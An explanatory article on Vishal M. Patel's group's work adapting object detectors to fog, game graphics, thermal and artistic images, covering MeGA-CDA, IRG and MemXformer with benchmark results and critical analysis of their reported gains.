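# Vishal M. Patel's research on adapting object detectors to new visual conditions

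## Why do object detectors fail on unfamiliar images, and what did Patel's group set out to do?

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it recognises in an image and names the object's category, such as car, person or bus. Engineers train it on thousands of images in which people have already drawn and named the boxes. The detector usually works well on new images similar to these, but can work badly on other kinds. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors*, Oza, Sindagi and colleagues (2021) describe a typical case in which a detector trained on clear-weather street scenes finds the cars in such scenes but misses several in fog. In their other examples, a detector trained on ordinary photographs misses people and cars in thermal images, and one trained on scenes from a video game misses cars in real streets.

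This difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on is called domain shift. The labelled training images form the source domain, and the images the model must work on form the target domain. Besides fog, Gopalan, Li and colleagues (2015) list other causes in *Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*: lighting, viewpoint, blur, resolution, occlusion and the type of sensor. They add that an expert and a casual visitor can take very different pictures of the Eiffel Tower. Labelling new target images would solve much of the problem, but somebody would have to draw the boxes again for every city, camera and kind of weather. Unsupervised domain adaptation avoids this work by adapting the model with labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

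Vishal M. Patel, an electrical and computer engineer at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote that 2015 monograph and a shorter survey of visual domain adaptation the same year, both with the same three colleagues. Most of the field then worked on recognition, or naming what an image shows, and the monograph covers detection in its chapter on recent advances and open problems. At Johns Hopkins, Patel took up detection with Poojan Oza, Vishwanath Sindagi, Vibashan VS and others.

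### From image to labelled box

Most of the research on adapting detectors, the Johns Hopkins work included, starts from one design. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, built a single network that works in three steps:

1. A feature extractor turns the image into feature maps, grids of numbers in which each position summarises a patch of the image.
2. A region proposal network slides over this grid. At each position it tries nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes), scores each for the chance that it holds an object of any kind, and adjusts its edges. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, which makes over 20,000 reference boxes. Some 300 of the adjusted boxes, the region proposals, are enough for the next step.
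3. A classifier takes the features inside each region proposal, assigns a category or the verdict "background", and refines the box once more.

Both later steps use the same feature maps, so any change fog makes to the features affects both. A faded car can fail to receive a proposal, in which case the classifier never processes it, or it can receive a proposal and then be classified as background. A method that repairs only the classifier doesn't help detect cars that received no proposal.

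### How researchers score a detector

A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so researchers measure their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In these results, a box counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. This test is fairly lenient, since a predicted box the same size as the true one still passes when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

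Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the detector finds. Suppose a street scene has ten cars and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Precision is 75% and recall is 60%. In fog, the same detector might draw four boxes, three of them correct. Precision is still 75%, but recall has halved to 30%, so someone who measured only precision would miss the decline.

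A detector also assigns a confidence to every box. Lowering the confidence threshold yields more boxes, usually with higher recall and lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this figure over the object categories. Each category has equal weight, so a rare one such as trains affects the score as much as a common one such as cars.

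An mAP of 37 on foggy images is hard to interpret without two reference points. The source-only model is trained on source images and tested on the target without adaptation. The oracle is trained with target labels, and its score is taken as what adaptation could reach. The share of the gap closed is the adapted model's gain over the source-only model, divided by the oracle's gain over the source-only model. In a hypothetical case where the source-only model scores 25, the adapted model 37 and the oracle 45, adaptation has gained 12 of a possible 20 points and closed 60% of the gap. The percentage also depends on the source-only score, so if that were 20, the same 37 would close 68% of the gap.

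### What adaptation can and cannot achieve in theory

Why should unlabelled images help at all? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier in a new domain. For every classifier in a fixed class of candidates:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence compares the two domains by how often pairs of candidate models disagree on images from each. Half the divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rate on source images and its rate on target images. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves.

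The proof is short. On target images, a classifier's error is at most the best joint model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate can exceed their rate of disagreement on source images by no more than half the divergence. And on source images they cannot disagree more often than their two source errors added together. Summing these pieces gives the bound. (With finite samples of unlabelled images a further term appears, and it shrinks as the samples grow.)

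The bound is useful because researchers can estimate the divergence without labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that the error of a classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples gives an estimate of a closely related divergence. A higher error means the domains are closer. Much of the later work on detectors follows from this. If researchers can train a detector whose features look the same for both domains, the divergence term falls.

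λ is a different matter. Oza and colleagues reproduce the bound with the last term written only as a constant, and this is true in a narrow sense, since λ does not change from one candidate classifier to the next. It does change with the features, though, and the features are exactly what adaptation alters. Suppose training makes foggy trucks produce the same features as buses in clear weather. A program that compares the two domains may now find no difference between them, so the divergence looks excellent. Yet any classifier that answers "bus" to those features is right in the clear and wrong in the fog, and one that answers "truck" has the opposite problem. No one model suits both domains any more. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of zero and a λ of 40%, the bound promises only that the target error will not exceed 45%.

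According to the original paper, when even the best joint model does poorly, training on the source domain cannot be expected to produce a good model for the target. Measuring λ would require target labels, which this setting lacks, so a team that aligns features has to assume that λ stays small. The proof also covers only binary classifiers, while a detector has to place boxes and choose among several categories. For detection, the bound therefore motivates certain methods but does not guarantee their results.

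### The survey and its six families of methods

Oza, Sindagi, VS and Patel wrote their survey because existing surveys dealt mainly with image classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel), and the one earlier review of detection was limited. They released it in 2021, and it appeared in print in the 2024 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Patel's laboratory, the JHU VIU Lab, dates the journal version to 2022, the year in the article's digital identifier.

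Detection is harder than classification even without a domain shift. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes an earlier version of the same detector, explains that a detector must process many candidate locations and also place its boxes accurately. Adapting a detector is harder too. Aligning whole images makes some sense for a classifier, which gives one answer per image, but street scenes differ in layout and in how many objects they hold. Oza and colleagues relay the argument that forcing an image with one car to resemble an image with several risks matching the wrong things. Much of a street image is also road, wall and sky, and aligning those regions does little to help the detector find objects.

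The survey lists about fifty methods, nearly all from 2018 to 2021, and sorts them into six families. In adversarial feature learning, the most popular, researchers train a second network to distinguish source features from target features while training the detector to produce features that the second network cannot distinguish. In pseudo-label self-training, they run the source-trained detector on the target images, then train on its confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. Image-to-image translation redraws source images in the style of the target, or the reverse, to narrow the gap before the images reach the detector. Domain randomization redraws source images in many styles so that the detector does not rely on any one of them. Mean-teacher training uses two copies of the detector, a student that learns from the teacher's predictions and a teacher whose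 parameters are a running average of the student's. Graph reasoning represents the relations between objects in an image as a graph and trains the detector to keep those relations the same across domains.

Many methods combine several of these approaches. In terms of the bound, adversarial learning reduces the divergence but does not control λ unless something keeps each class aligned across domains, such as buses with buses. Self-training tries to reduce the target error directly, but its labels are predictions from a model already known to fail on these images, and training on wrong predictions reinforces them. Most of the ingenuity in self-training methods therefore goes into filtering the labels.

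### The benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on pairs of existing datasets, treating one as the source and hiding the training labels of the other. Oza and colleagues describe the pairs that matter most for the group's results:

| Source → target | What changes | Categories scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | Weather | 8 |
| Sim10K → Cityscapes | Game graphics to real streets | 1 (car) |
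| KITTI → Cityscapes, and the reverse | Camera and place | 1 (car) |
| Pascal VOC → Clipart | Photographs to clip art | 20 |
| Pascal VOC → Watercolor | Photographs to paintings | 6 |

The driving tests center on Cityscapes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues drew its images from stereo video of streets in 50 cities, as described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). The adaptation benchmark uses 2,975 of these images for training and 500 for testing, with boxes for people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. According to *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021), Cityscapes officially has 500 validation images and a separate test set of 1,525, so the benchmark's 500 test images match the validation set in number.

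Foggy Cityscapes adds computer-generated fog to the same photographs. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of daytime fog, which mixes each pixel's original colour with the colour of the light in the air. The share of the original colour that remains is exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is the distance from the camera in metres and β sets the thickness of the fog. At β = 0.01, an object 50 metres away retains about 61% of its colour and one at 150 metres about 22%. Visibility, the distance at which 5% remains, is then roughly 300 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues got the distances from the stereo pairs and repaired the many holes and errors in the resulting depth maps by fitting flat surfaces to small patches of the image.

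Because the fog is added to existing photographs, the original bounding boxes still apply, and the streets, cars and camera are unchanged. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from the fog. The shift is also simpler than a real one, since real fog drifts in patches and real foggy days bring different traffic. Sakaridis and colleagues evaluated their own models on 101 real photographs of foggy driving, but the adaptation benchmark tests on the synthetic images.

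The other driving pairs involve only cars, so their mAP is the average precision for cars. Sim10K has 10,000 images rendered by the engine of the game *Grand Theft Auto*, with 58,701 labelled cars. The labels take almost no effort to produce because the software already has each car's position. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images of real traffic, taken with cameras that differ from those of Cityscapes in resolution, distortion and viewing angle. Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs in 20 categories, from aeroplanes to sheep. Clipart has 1,000 images in the same 20 categories, and Watercolor has 2,000 images in six categories, half for training and half for testing. The texture of objects changes completely in Clipart and Watercolor, which is a much larger change than from a clear street to a foggy one.

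### Three settings, each with less to work with

In a December 2021 talk that Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute announced as *Domain adaptive object detection*, Patel divided the group's work into unsupervised, source-free and fully test-time adaptation. These differ in what the person adapting the detector needs to have available.

Unsupervised domain adaptation requires the most data, both the labelled source images and a pool of unlabelled target images. The group's main method for it, MeGA-CDA, aligns features one category at a time to keep trucks from being mistaken for buses.

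Source-free adaptation needs only the trained model and unlabelled target images. Privacy rules, legal limits or the volume of data can prevent the source images from being shared along with the model. Without source images, the usual approach of training a network to tell the two domains apart is impossible, so the group's method, IRG, has to get its training signal from the target images and the model itself.

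In online adaptation, the setting of the group's MemXformer, the trained detector adapts to new images that arrive one at a time, and it processes each image only once. It can't search a pool of target images for the most reliable pseudo-labels or undo a bad update on a second pass. It also has to keep detecting objects while it adapts.

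## How does MeGA-CDA adapt a detector when the labelled training images are available?

MeGA-CDA aligns the features of source and target images separately for each object category. It builds on adversarial alignment, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced for image classifiers in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014).

### Adversarial alignment and gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky attached a second network, the discriminator, to the feature extractor. Training adjusts the discriminator to predict an image's domain from its features, and adjusts the feature extractor to make those predictions worse. This requires no manual labelling, since the researchers already know which dataset each image came from. A classifier also trains on the labelled source images, which keeps the features useful. Without it, the feature extractor could make the domains indistinguishable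 by producing the same numbers for every image.

A network learns by gradient descent. For each parameter, training computes how the loss (the measure of error) would change if the parameter rose slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The computation runs backwards through the network, from output to input. Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. On the way forward it leaves the features unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −w, so each update changes the feature extractor's parameters by

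−(step size) × (gradient of classification loss − w × gradient of domain loss)

The discriminator's parameters receive the ordinary gradient, so one training run serves both aims. Ganin and Lempitsky link the discriminator to the bound fairly directly by showing that the best discriminator gives an upper limit on the divergence, provided the discriminator network is flexible enough. A weak discriminator can fail to separate the domains even when they differ, so its failure alone is poor evidence that they match.

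Yuhua Chen and colleagues brought the technique to detectors in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018). They used one discriminator on the feature map of the whole image and another on the features of each region proposal. On the fog benchmark, their method scores 27.6 mAP, compared with 24.4 for the source-only model.

This kind of discriminator is trained to label every part of a foggy image "target", even though fog is much thicker over distant objects than over near ones. In *Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions*, Sindagi, Oza and colleagues (2019) therefore predicted the weather instead of the domain. Their second network estimates from the features how much of the original light gets through the haze at each point, and gradient reversal trains the feature extractor to remove that information. A standard image-processing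 rule provides the correct values for training, so the method needs no extra labels. They also added small correction blocks to the feature extractor for the target images.

This approach reached 39.3 mAP on the fog benchmark and raised the score on simulated rain from 21.8 to 36.1. The gain on 4,322 photographs of real haze was much smaller, from 30.9 to 34.1. The detector found more cars in those photographs, but its score for people fell from 46.6 to 37.4, so it isn't clearly better for driving.

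### Negative transfer

Predicting the domain ignores the objects' classes, so aligning features this way can match objects of different classes. In *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2018) give the example of cats in the source domain being matched to dogs in the target domain. The alignment makes the two domains harder to tell apart but causes the classifier to mislabel objects, which is known as negative transfer.

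*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example using points on a line. Source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 lies between −½ and 1½" classifies every point in both domains correctly. If the feature extractor adds 1 to each source point and subtracts 1 from each target point, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can tell them apart better than chance. But class 1 now occupies the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier's source and target error rates therefore add up to 100%, which raises the λ of the bound from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target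 point wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that perfect alignment makes some error unavoidable whenever the categories occur in different proportions in the two domains. This problem is largely absent from the fog benchmark because its clear and foggy images show the same streets, but it could arise when a detector is adapted from one city to another.

To fix this, Pei and colleagues gave each category its own discriminator. Since target images have no labels, they weighted each image's features by the classifier's predicted probabilities. An image that the classifier rates 80% cat and 20% dog counts mainly towards the cat alignment. This suits a classifier, which deals with one object per image. The Johns Hopkins group tried the same weighting on a detector's region proposals and reports in the *Supplementary Material for “MeGA-CDA”* (2021) that it scored 26.3 on the fog benchmark, less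 than two points above no adaptation.

### The steps of MeGA-CDA

VS, Gupta and colleagues (2021) moved the category discriminators from the region proposals to the feature map of the whole image in *MeGA-CDA* (memory-guided attention for category-aware domain adaptation).

The method keeps a global discriminator, which predicts the domain at every position of the feature map. If D is its output, and the correct answers are 1 for source and 0 for target, the loss is

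Σ (1 − D(source feature))² + Σ D(target feature)²

where the sums run over all positions. The discriminator's training lowers this loss, and gradient reversal makes the feature extractor's training raise it. (The equation in the original paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward the discriminator for wrong answers and conflicts with the text around it. Oza and colleagues give the loss without it.) When the features carry no trace of the domain, the best the discriminator can do on equal numbers of source and target positions is to output 0.5 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.25.

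Besides the global discriminator, MeGA-CDA has one discriminator per category, eight in total on the fog benchmark. Each should receive only the features of its own category, such as buses. Labelled boxes show where the buses are in the source images, but the target images have no boxes, so the method needs another way to decide whether each position in a foggy image belongs to a bus.

MeGA-CDA keeps a memory of 20 vectors for each category, each the same length as the feature vectors. Only labelled source images update the memory. When an image contains buses, training compares each vector in the bus memory with the features inside the bus boxes, then adds to it an average of those features, weighted toward the most similar. If the image has no buses, the bus memory doesn't change. Two penalties keep the vectors close to real features and discourage duplicates. Over time, the 20 vectors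 come to represent typical bus features, and the updates keep them current as the feature extractor changes during training.

Reading works the same way for both domains. For a feature f and memory items m₁ to m₂₀, the weight of item j is

qⱼ = exp(mⱼ · f) / Σₗ exp(mₗ · f)

and the retrieved vector is the sum of the items multiplied by their weights. If f comes from a bus, the bus memory should return something similar to it. If f comes from a wall, the memory can still only return a mixture of bus items, which should look quite different. The similarity between f and the retrieved vector therefore indicates whether a bus is present.

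In an example with invented numbers, a memory holds two items, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The feature (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 0 with them, which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The retrieved vector is (0.73, 0.27), and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.94. The feature (−1, 0) retrieves about (0.27, 0.73), with a cosine similarity of −0.35. MeGA-CDA thresholds the similarity at 0.5, so the attention map is 1 at the first feature's position and 0 at the second's. Multiplying the feature map by the attention map zeroes out all positions except those that seem to belong to the category, and the result goes to that category's discriminator.

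With plain cosine similarity, the attention maps covered only parts of the cars, so VS and colleagues added small networks that transform the feature and the retrieved vector before comparing them. They trained these networks on the source images, where the labelled boxes show which positions should score high and which low. With this learned similarity, the maps in their examples cover most of each car.

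The total training loss is

detection loss + 0.01 × global loss + 0.01 × sum of category losses + 0.1 × memory loss

Each training step takes one source image and one target image, but the detection loss uses only the source image. Only the discriminators use the memories and attention maps, so the finished detector can run without them, as fast as an ordinary detector.

This design is somewhat circular, because the memories and the learned similarity both come from source features but are used to identify categories in target features that are not yet aligned. If fog makes a truck's features resemble those of a bus, the bus memory will return a close match, and the bus discriminator will then help reinforce the error. The global discriminator may reduce this risk by roughly aligning the domains. The method depends on the attention maps picking the right category on target images, but VS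 and colleagues only show maps for selected images and don't measure how often they are right.

### Results on fog, game graphics and other cameras

| Source → target | Source-only | MeGA-CDA | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | 24.4 | 41.8 | 43.5 | 91% |
| Sim10K → Cityscapes | 34.3 | 44.8 | 62.7 | 37% |
| KITTI → Cityscapes | 30.2 | 43.0 | not given | – |
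| Cityscapes → KITTI | 53.5 | 75.5 | not given | – |

In fog, the adapted detector scores close to the oracle overall and slightly above it for people, riders and bicycles. This can happen because the oracle is also a trained detector, and not necessarily the best possible one. Trucks account for 70% of the remaining difference, with the adapted detector scoring 25.4 and the oracle 35.2.

Game graphics are a much harder case. The table's percentages cover eight categories for fog and only cars for the game, but the difference is even larger for cars alone, where the method closes 98% of the gap in fog. The game is probably harder because it changes the streets, the cars and the way they look, while the fog benchmark changes only the visibility. In the game experiment, VS and colleagues also aligned an additional, earlier layer because it worked better. With cars as the only category, the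 category mechanism can only separate cars from background.

KITTI to Cityscapes has no oracle score of its own, but the 62.7 from the Sim10K experiment can be used because the target is the same. By that measure, the method closes about 39% of the gap between the two sets of real photographs. The gain from Cityscapes to KITTI is larger, at 22 points, but there is no oracle score to compare it with.

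*Meta-UDA* (VS, Poster and colleagues, 2021) adapts detectors to thermal images, which differ even more from ordinary photographs. It used global adversarial alignment at both the image and proposal levels, and added meta-learning to find better starting parameters for the detector. Training takes a trial adaptation step, measures the loss on held-out images from both domains, and uses that loss to correct the starting parameters. It makes this correction every three steps because waiting for a full pass over the data would require too much computation.

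On KAIST, a dataset of pedestrians filmed by day and night, adaptation raised the score from 9.1 to 24.6, compared with 43.9 for an oracle. Alignment without meta-learning already reached 23.2. On DSIAC, a US Army dataset of civilian and military vehicles at distances of one to five kilometres, adaptation raised the score from 5.2 to 9.1, closing 6% of the gap to the oracle's 71.4. Distance only partly explains this small gain, because even at one kilometre, where the oracle scored 100, adaptation raised the score only from 32.2 to 41.9.

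### How much of the gain comes from the categories?

VS and colleagues tested the parts of MeGA-CDA by adding them one at a time on the fog benchmark. Layers 4 and 5 in the table are the last two blocks of the feature extractor. The last column averages the seven categories other than trains.

| Version | Layers aligned | mAP | Train | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | none | 24.4 | 9.1 | 26.6 |
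| Global discriminator only | 5 | 36.2 | 28.1 | 37.6 |
| + category discriminators, cosine similarity | 5 | 36.8 | 27.9 | 38.1 |
| + learned similarity (full method) | 5 | 38.9 | 48.7 | 37.5 |
| Category discriminators, cosine similarity | 4 and 5 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 41.6 |
| Full method | 4 and 5 | 41.8 | 46.9 | 41.0 |

The global discriminator alone, which ignores categories, raises the score from 24.4 to 36.2. (Its eight category scores average 36.4, so the published mean is slightly off.) The full method at the same layer reaches 38.9. This gain comes entirely from trains, whose score rises from 28.1 to 48.7. The other seven categories fall slightly on balance, with buses gaining 2.2 points and motorcycles losing 2.8. With two layers, replacing cosine similarity with the learned version has much the same effect. Trains gain 17.9 points and the rest fall, trucks most of all.

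A large improvement on trains is still useful, and it may come from the method preventing negative transfer. But trains are rare in these streets, so a few objects can greatly change their score and therefore the mAP. If category-wise alignment worked as intended, one would expect at least trucks and buses to improve too.

Aligning a second layer helps nearly every category. But the table has no run with only global discriminators at both layers, so we can't tell how much of the final 41.8 depends on the category mechanism. The supplementary material partly fills this gap by testing a version with several discriminators per image but no attention maps to route the features. It scores 37.2, compared with 38.7 when features are routed by cosine similarity. The train category again accounts for over nine-tenths of the difference. It is also unclear which configuration produced the 38.7, since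 the main paper reports 36.8 for the cosine-similarity version at one layer and 40.0 at two.

The finished MeGA-CDA detector improves on the source-only model in every category, by between 8 and 38 points, so VS and colleagues can fairly write that their method "performs consistently well across all categories". They take this as evidence for category-wise alignment, but the evidence is weak because most of the improvement is already there with the global discriminator alone.

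The strength of that global baseline also varies between papers. Sindagi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MeGA-CDA, tested a single global discriminator at the same layer and got 30.0. Their source-only model had the same score as MeGA-CDA's in each of the eight categories. The two papers used different learning rates and training schedules, which may explain the difference. The 6.2-point gap between the two versions of the baseline is more than twice what the category mechanism adds at that layer.

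## How can a detector adapt without its training images, before or during use?

MeGA-CDA needs the labelled source images, but the people who deploy a detector may not have them because of privacy rules, ownership or the size of the dataset. In *Instance Relation Graph Guided Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, VS, Oza and Patel (2022) estimate that a trained detector takes up 0.5 to 1 gigabyte and its training images take up 10 to 100 gigabytes. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a 1-gigabyte model would take about 80 seconds to download, and 100 gigabytes of images would take more than two hours.

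The group has two methods for adapting a detector without its training images. IRG (instance relation graph) works offline, so adaptation finishes before anyone uses the detector. MemXformer can also adapt online, during use. Both combine self-training by a teacher model and a student model with contrastive learning, a way of learning features without labels.

### Learning from the detector's own predictions

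With the source images gone, the only labels left are the detector's own predictions. Both methods use the mean-teacher scheme from the survey, with a teacher and a student copy of the detector, and repeat three steps for each target image:

1. The teacher detects objects in a lightly altered version of the image, such as a mirror image. Its predictions with a confidence above 0.9 become pseudo-labels.
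2. The student receives a heavily altered version, with changed colours, blur or erased patches, and trains to reproduce the pseudo-labels.
3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, following the rule: new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.

At each step, the teacher moves a tenth of the way toward the student in IRG (α = 0.9) and a hundredth in MemXformer (α = 0.99), so one bad update to the student changes the next labels very little. The heavy alterations force the student to find the same objects under worse conditions than the teacher had. On the fog benchmark, giving lightly altered images to the teacher and heavily altered ones to the student scored 34.3 mAP, compared with 32.2 when both received lightly altered images and 29.9 when both received heavily altered ones.

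Dai, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *CGSA* that most source-free detectors still use pseudo-labels or some form of teacher-student training. In *Periodically Exchange Teacher-Student for Source-Free Object Detection*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out that if the domain shift makes the teacher's predictions collapse, the student's accuracy collapses too.

The confidence threshold is only a partial safeguard, because a detector can be confidently wrong. VS and colleagues show a bus in fog with several region proposals, each overlapping the true box by more than 0.9. Although the proposals cover almost the same pixels, the source-trained detector labels one a car with 18% confidence, another a truck with 93% and another a bus with 29%, so only the wrong label "truck" passes the threshold.

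In other work the group tried to judge the labels better. For *Mixture of Teacher Experts for Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2022), VS, Oza, Sindagi and Patel used several teachers and let the uncertainty of their predictions guide the student's training. Hegde, Sindagi and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Mean Teacher for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection*, worked with lidar, a laser sensor that maps a scene in three dimensions. They ran the teacher 15 times per scan with random parts of the network switched off and gave less weight to labels on which the runs disagreed, which raised the score for cars from 39.9 to 64.6 between two driving datasets, against 68.9 for the oracle. Hegde and Patel (2021), in *Attentive Prototypes for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection*, gave less weight to proposals whose features differed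 from those of a typical car, and on another pair of datasets went from 17.3 to 52.1 with the same oracle. (Both lidar papers require an overlap of 0.7, so their scores aren't comparable with the others here.)

IRG keeps the fixed threshold but changes the features. If nearly identical boxes produced nearly identical features, shifting a box slightly could no longer change its predicted label from "bus" to "truck".

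### Contrastive learning on region proposals

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two views of the same thing and different features to views of different things. The usual version for whole images makes two altered copies of each photograph, treats them as a positive pair, and uses the other photographs in the batch as negatives. It needs no labels, because the program tracks which photograph each copy came from.

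This doesn't carry over well to detection. A street scene contains many objects, so two views from the same image don't necessarily show the same object. The method also needs large batches to supply enough negatives, but a detector uses so much memory that VS and colleagues train on one image at a time.

Their solution uses what the detector already produces. The region proposal network usually places several boxes on each object, some a little to the left, some larger, some cutting off a corner, so each box gives a slightly different view of the object. But the proposals carry no category, so it isn't known which boxes belong together. Overlap isn't enough to group them, because two cars on opposite sides of the street don't overlap but should still count as a positive pair.

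### How the graph chooses the pairs

IRG takes 300 proposals from the teacher, whose lightly altered image makes its boxes more reliable, and extracts the features inside them for both copies of the detector. Each proposal becomes a node in a graph. Two small learned functions, f and g, transform the features, and the strength of the relation between proposals i and j is

eᵢⱼ = exp(f(vᵢ) · g(vⱼ)) / Σ exp(f(vᵢ) · g(vⱼ))

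where v stands for a proposal's features and the sum normalises the values. The result is a matrix of 300 × 300 relations. A threshold then turns it into labels. Pairs above the threshold are positive and the rest are negative.

VS and colleagues train the graph without true labels by using it to mix features. A graph layer replaces each proposal's features with a combination of features from related proposals. The detector's classifier then predicts class probabilities from both the original and the mixed features, and a distillation loss penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the graph relates a bus to a wall, mixing their features should change the probabilities and raise the loss. The same loss also penalises disagreement between student and teacher.

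The graph therefore learns to relate proposals that the classifier already treats alike, which gives it no independent evidence about what an object is. If the classifier confuses a foggy bus with a truck, the graph may well group the bus with trucks.

The contrastive loss uses the resulting pairs. For proposal i, with P(i) as its set of positives, it is

−log [ (1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ exp(qᵢ · kₚ) / Σₐ exp(qᵢ · kₐ) ]

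where q and k are two learned projections of the features, p runs over the positives, and a runs over all proposals except i itself. In an example with invented numbers, a proposal has one positive, with a dot product of 2, and two negatives, each with a dot product of 0. The fraction is e² / (e² + 2), or about 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If one of the negatives also had a dot product of 2, the fraction would fall to 0.47 and the loss would rise to 0.76. Training lowers the loss by moving positives closer and negatives away. It applies the contrastive loss only to the student, and the teacher follows through the moving average.

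### IRG's results

| Source → target | Source-only | Mean teacher | IRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | 25.2 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| Sim10K → Cityscapes | 32.0 | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| KITTI → Cityscapes | 33.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Pascal VOC → Watercolor | 44.6 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Pascal VOC → Clipart | 27.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 |

The middle column shows results for teacher–student training alone. In fog, it closes 51% of the gap to the oracle's 43.1, and the full method closes 66%. Adding the graph and its distillation loss raises the score from 34.3 to 35.9, and adding the contrastive loss raises it to 37.1. VS and colleagues write that the contrastive loss adds 1.9 points and the whole method adds 3.5 over the mean teacher, but the gains in their tables are 1.2 and 2.8. MeGA-CDA, which uses the source images, reaches 41.8.

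VS and colleagues compared the learned graph with three simpler ways of choosing the pairs. Using the detector's own class predictions gave 36.2, standard k-means clustering of the features gave 36.5, and a frozen graph that never trains gave 36.2. The learned graph scored only 0.6 to 0.9 points higher, a gap that chance differences between training runs might explain. Contrastive learning on proposals seems to help regardless of how the pairs are chosen.

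The example of a foggy bus motivated IRG, but the method's results for buses and trucks are mixed. Compared with the plain mean teacher, IRG raises the score for buses from 37.2 to 39.6 but lowers the score for trucks from 29.2 to 24.4. The overall gain comes from riders, cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles.

Outside the fog benchmark, IRG adds more to the mean teacher, between 5 and 6 points on Sim10K, KITTI and Watercolor. It is weaker on Clipart, where the adapted detector scores below the unadapted one in seven of the 20 categories, and the score for aeroplanes falls from 35.6 to 20.3. IRG's Clipart average of 31.5 is also slightly below the 31.8 of DANN, a version of Ganin and Lempitsky's adversarial alignment that uses source images, although VS and colleagues describe IRG as 0.3 points above. They identify one cause of failure on artistic images. When an object is tiny, partly hidden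 or drawn in a very different style, the region proposal network may place no box on it, which leaves contrastive learning with no proposal for that object.

### Adapting during use with MemXformer

Offline adaptation requires knowing the target domain and collecting images of it in advance. *Towards Online Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (VS, Oza and Patel, 2022) removes this requirement by updating the detector as each image arrives, starting from the parameters it had after the previous image.

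A single image is a poor basis for contrastive learning because it may contain one bus and no trucks. MemXformer therefore stores features from earlier images in a memory of 1,024 vectors. (The results tables list the method as MemCLR, after its contrastive loss.) Without labelled source images, MemXformer can't keep a separate memory for each category as MeGA-CDA does, so it uses one memory for all categories.

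The teacher's features update the memory. Two learned projections turn the features of each region proposal i into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The proposal's weight sᵢⱼ for memory item mⱼ is given by the formula MeGA-CDA uses for reading, with kᵢ in place of the feature f. Each item then becomes mⱼ + Σᵢ sᵢⱼvᵢ, rescaled to length 1. A proposal that resembles a few items mainly changes those, so over time the items should represent recurring patterns in the target images.

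For each proposal, the method compares the student's feature with all 1,024 items in the memory. It sums the items using the same kind of similarity weighting, and the result serves as the positive. The least similar 10% of the items, about 102 vectors, serve as negatives. The contrastive loss pulls the student's feature towards the positive and away from the negatives, and is added to the ordinary pseudo-label loss during training.

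A possible drawback is that reading the memory always returns something. If few trains have appeared so far, the "positive" for a train will be a blend of other objects, and the loss will pull the train's features towards them. The scores in fog are consistent with this. Online adaptation raises the score for trains only from 9.1 to 11.5, while offline adaptation, which can go through the images many times, raises it to 31.7. But rare objects also yield few pseudo-labels, so the memory may not be the cause.

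### Results online and offline

| Source → target | Source-only | Tent, online | MemXformer, online | MemXformer, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Foggy Cityscapes | 25.2 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| Sim10K → Cityscapes | 32.0 | 32.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| KITTI → Cityscapes | 33.9 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 46.8 |
| Pascal VOC → Watercolor | 44.6 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 |

In fog, MemXformer closes about 26% of the gap online and 70% offline. Much of this difference arises because the offline version trains repeatedly on the 2,975 target training images, while the online version passes once through 500 test images. VS and colleagues write that the online version outperforms several older methods that use source images, including two that score 34.3 and 35.1, but only the offline version, at 37.7, scores higher than those two.

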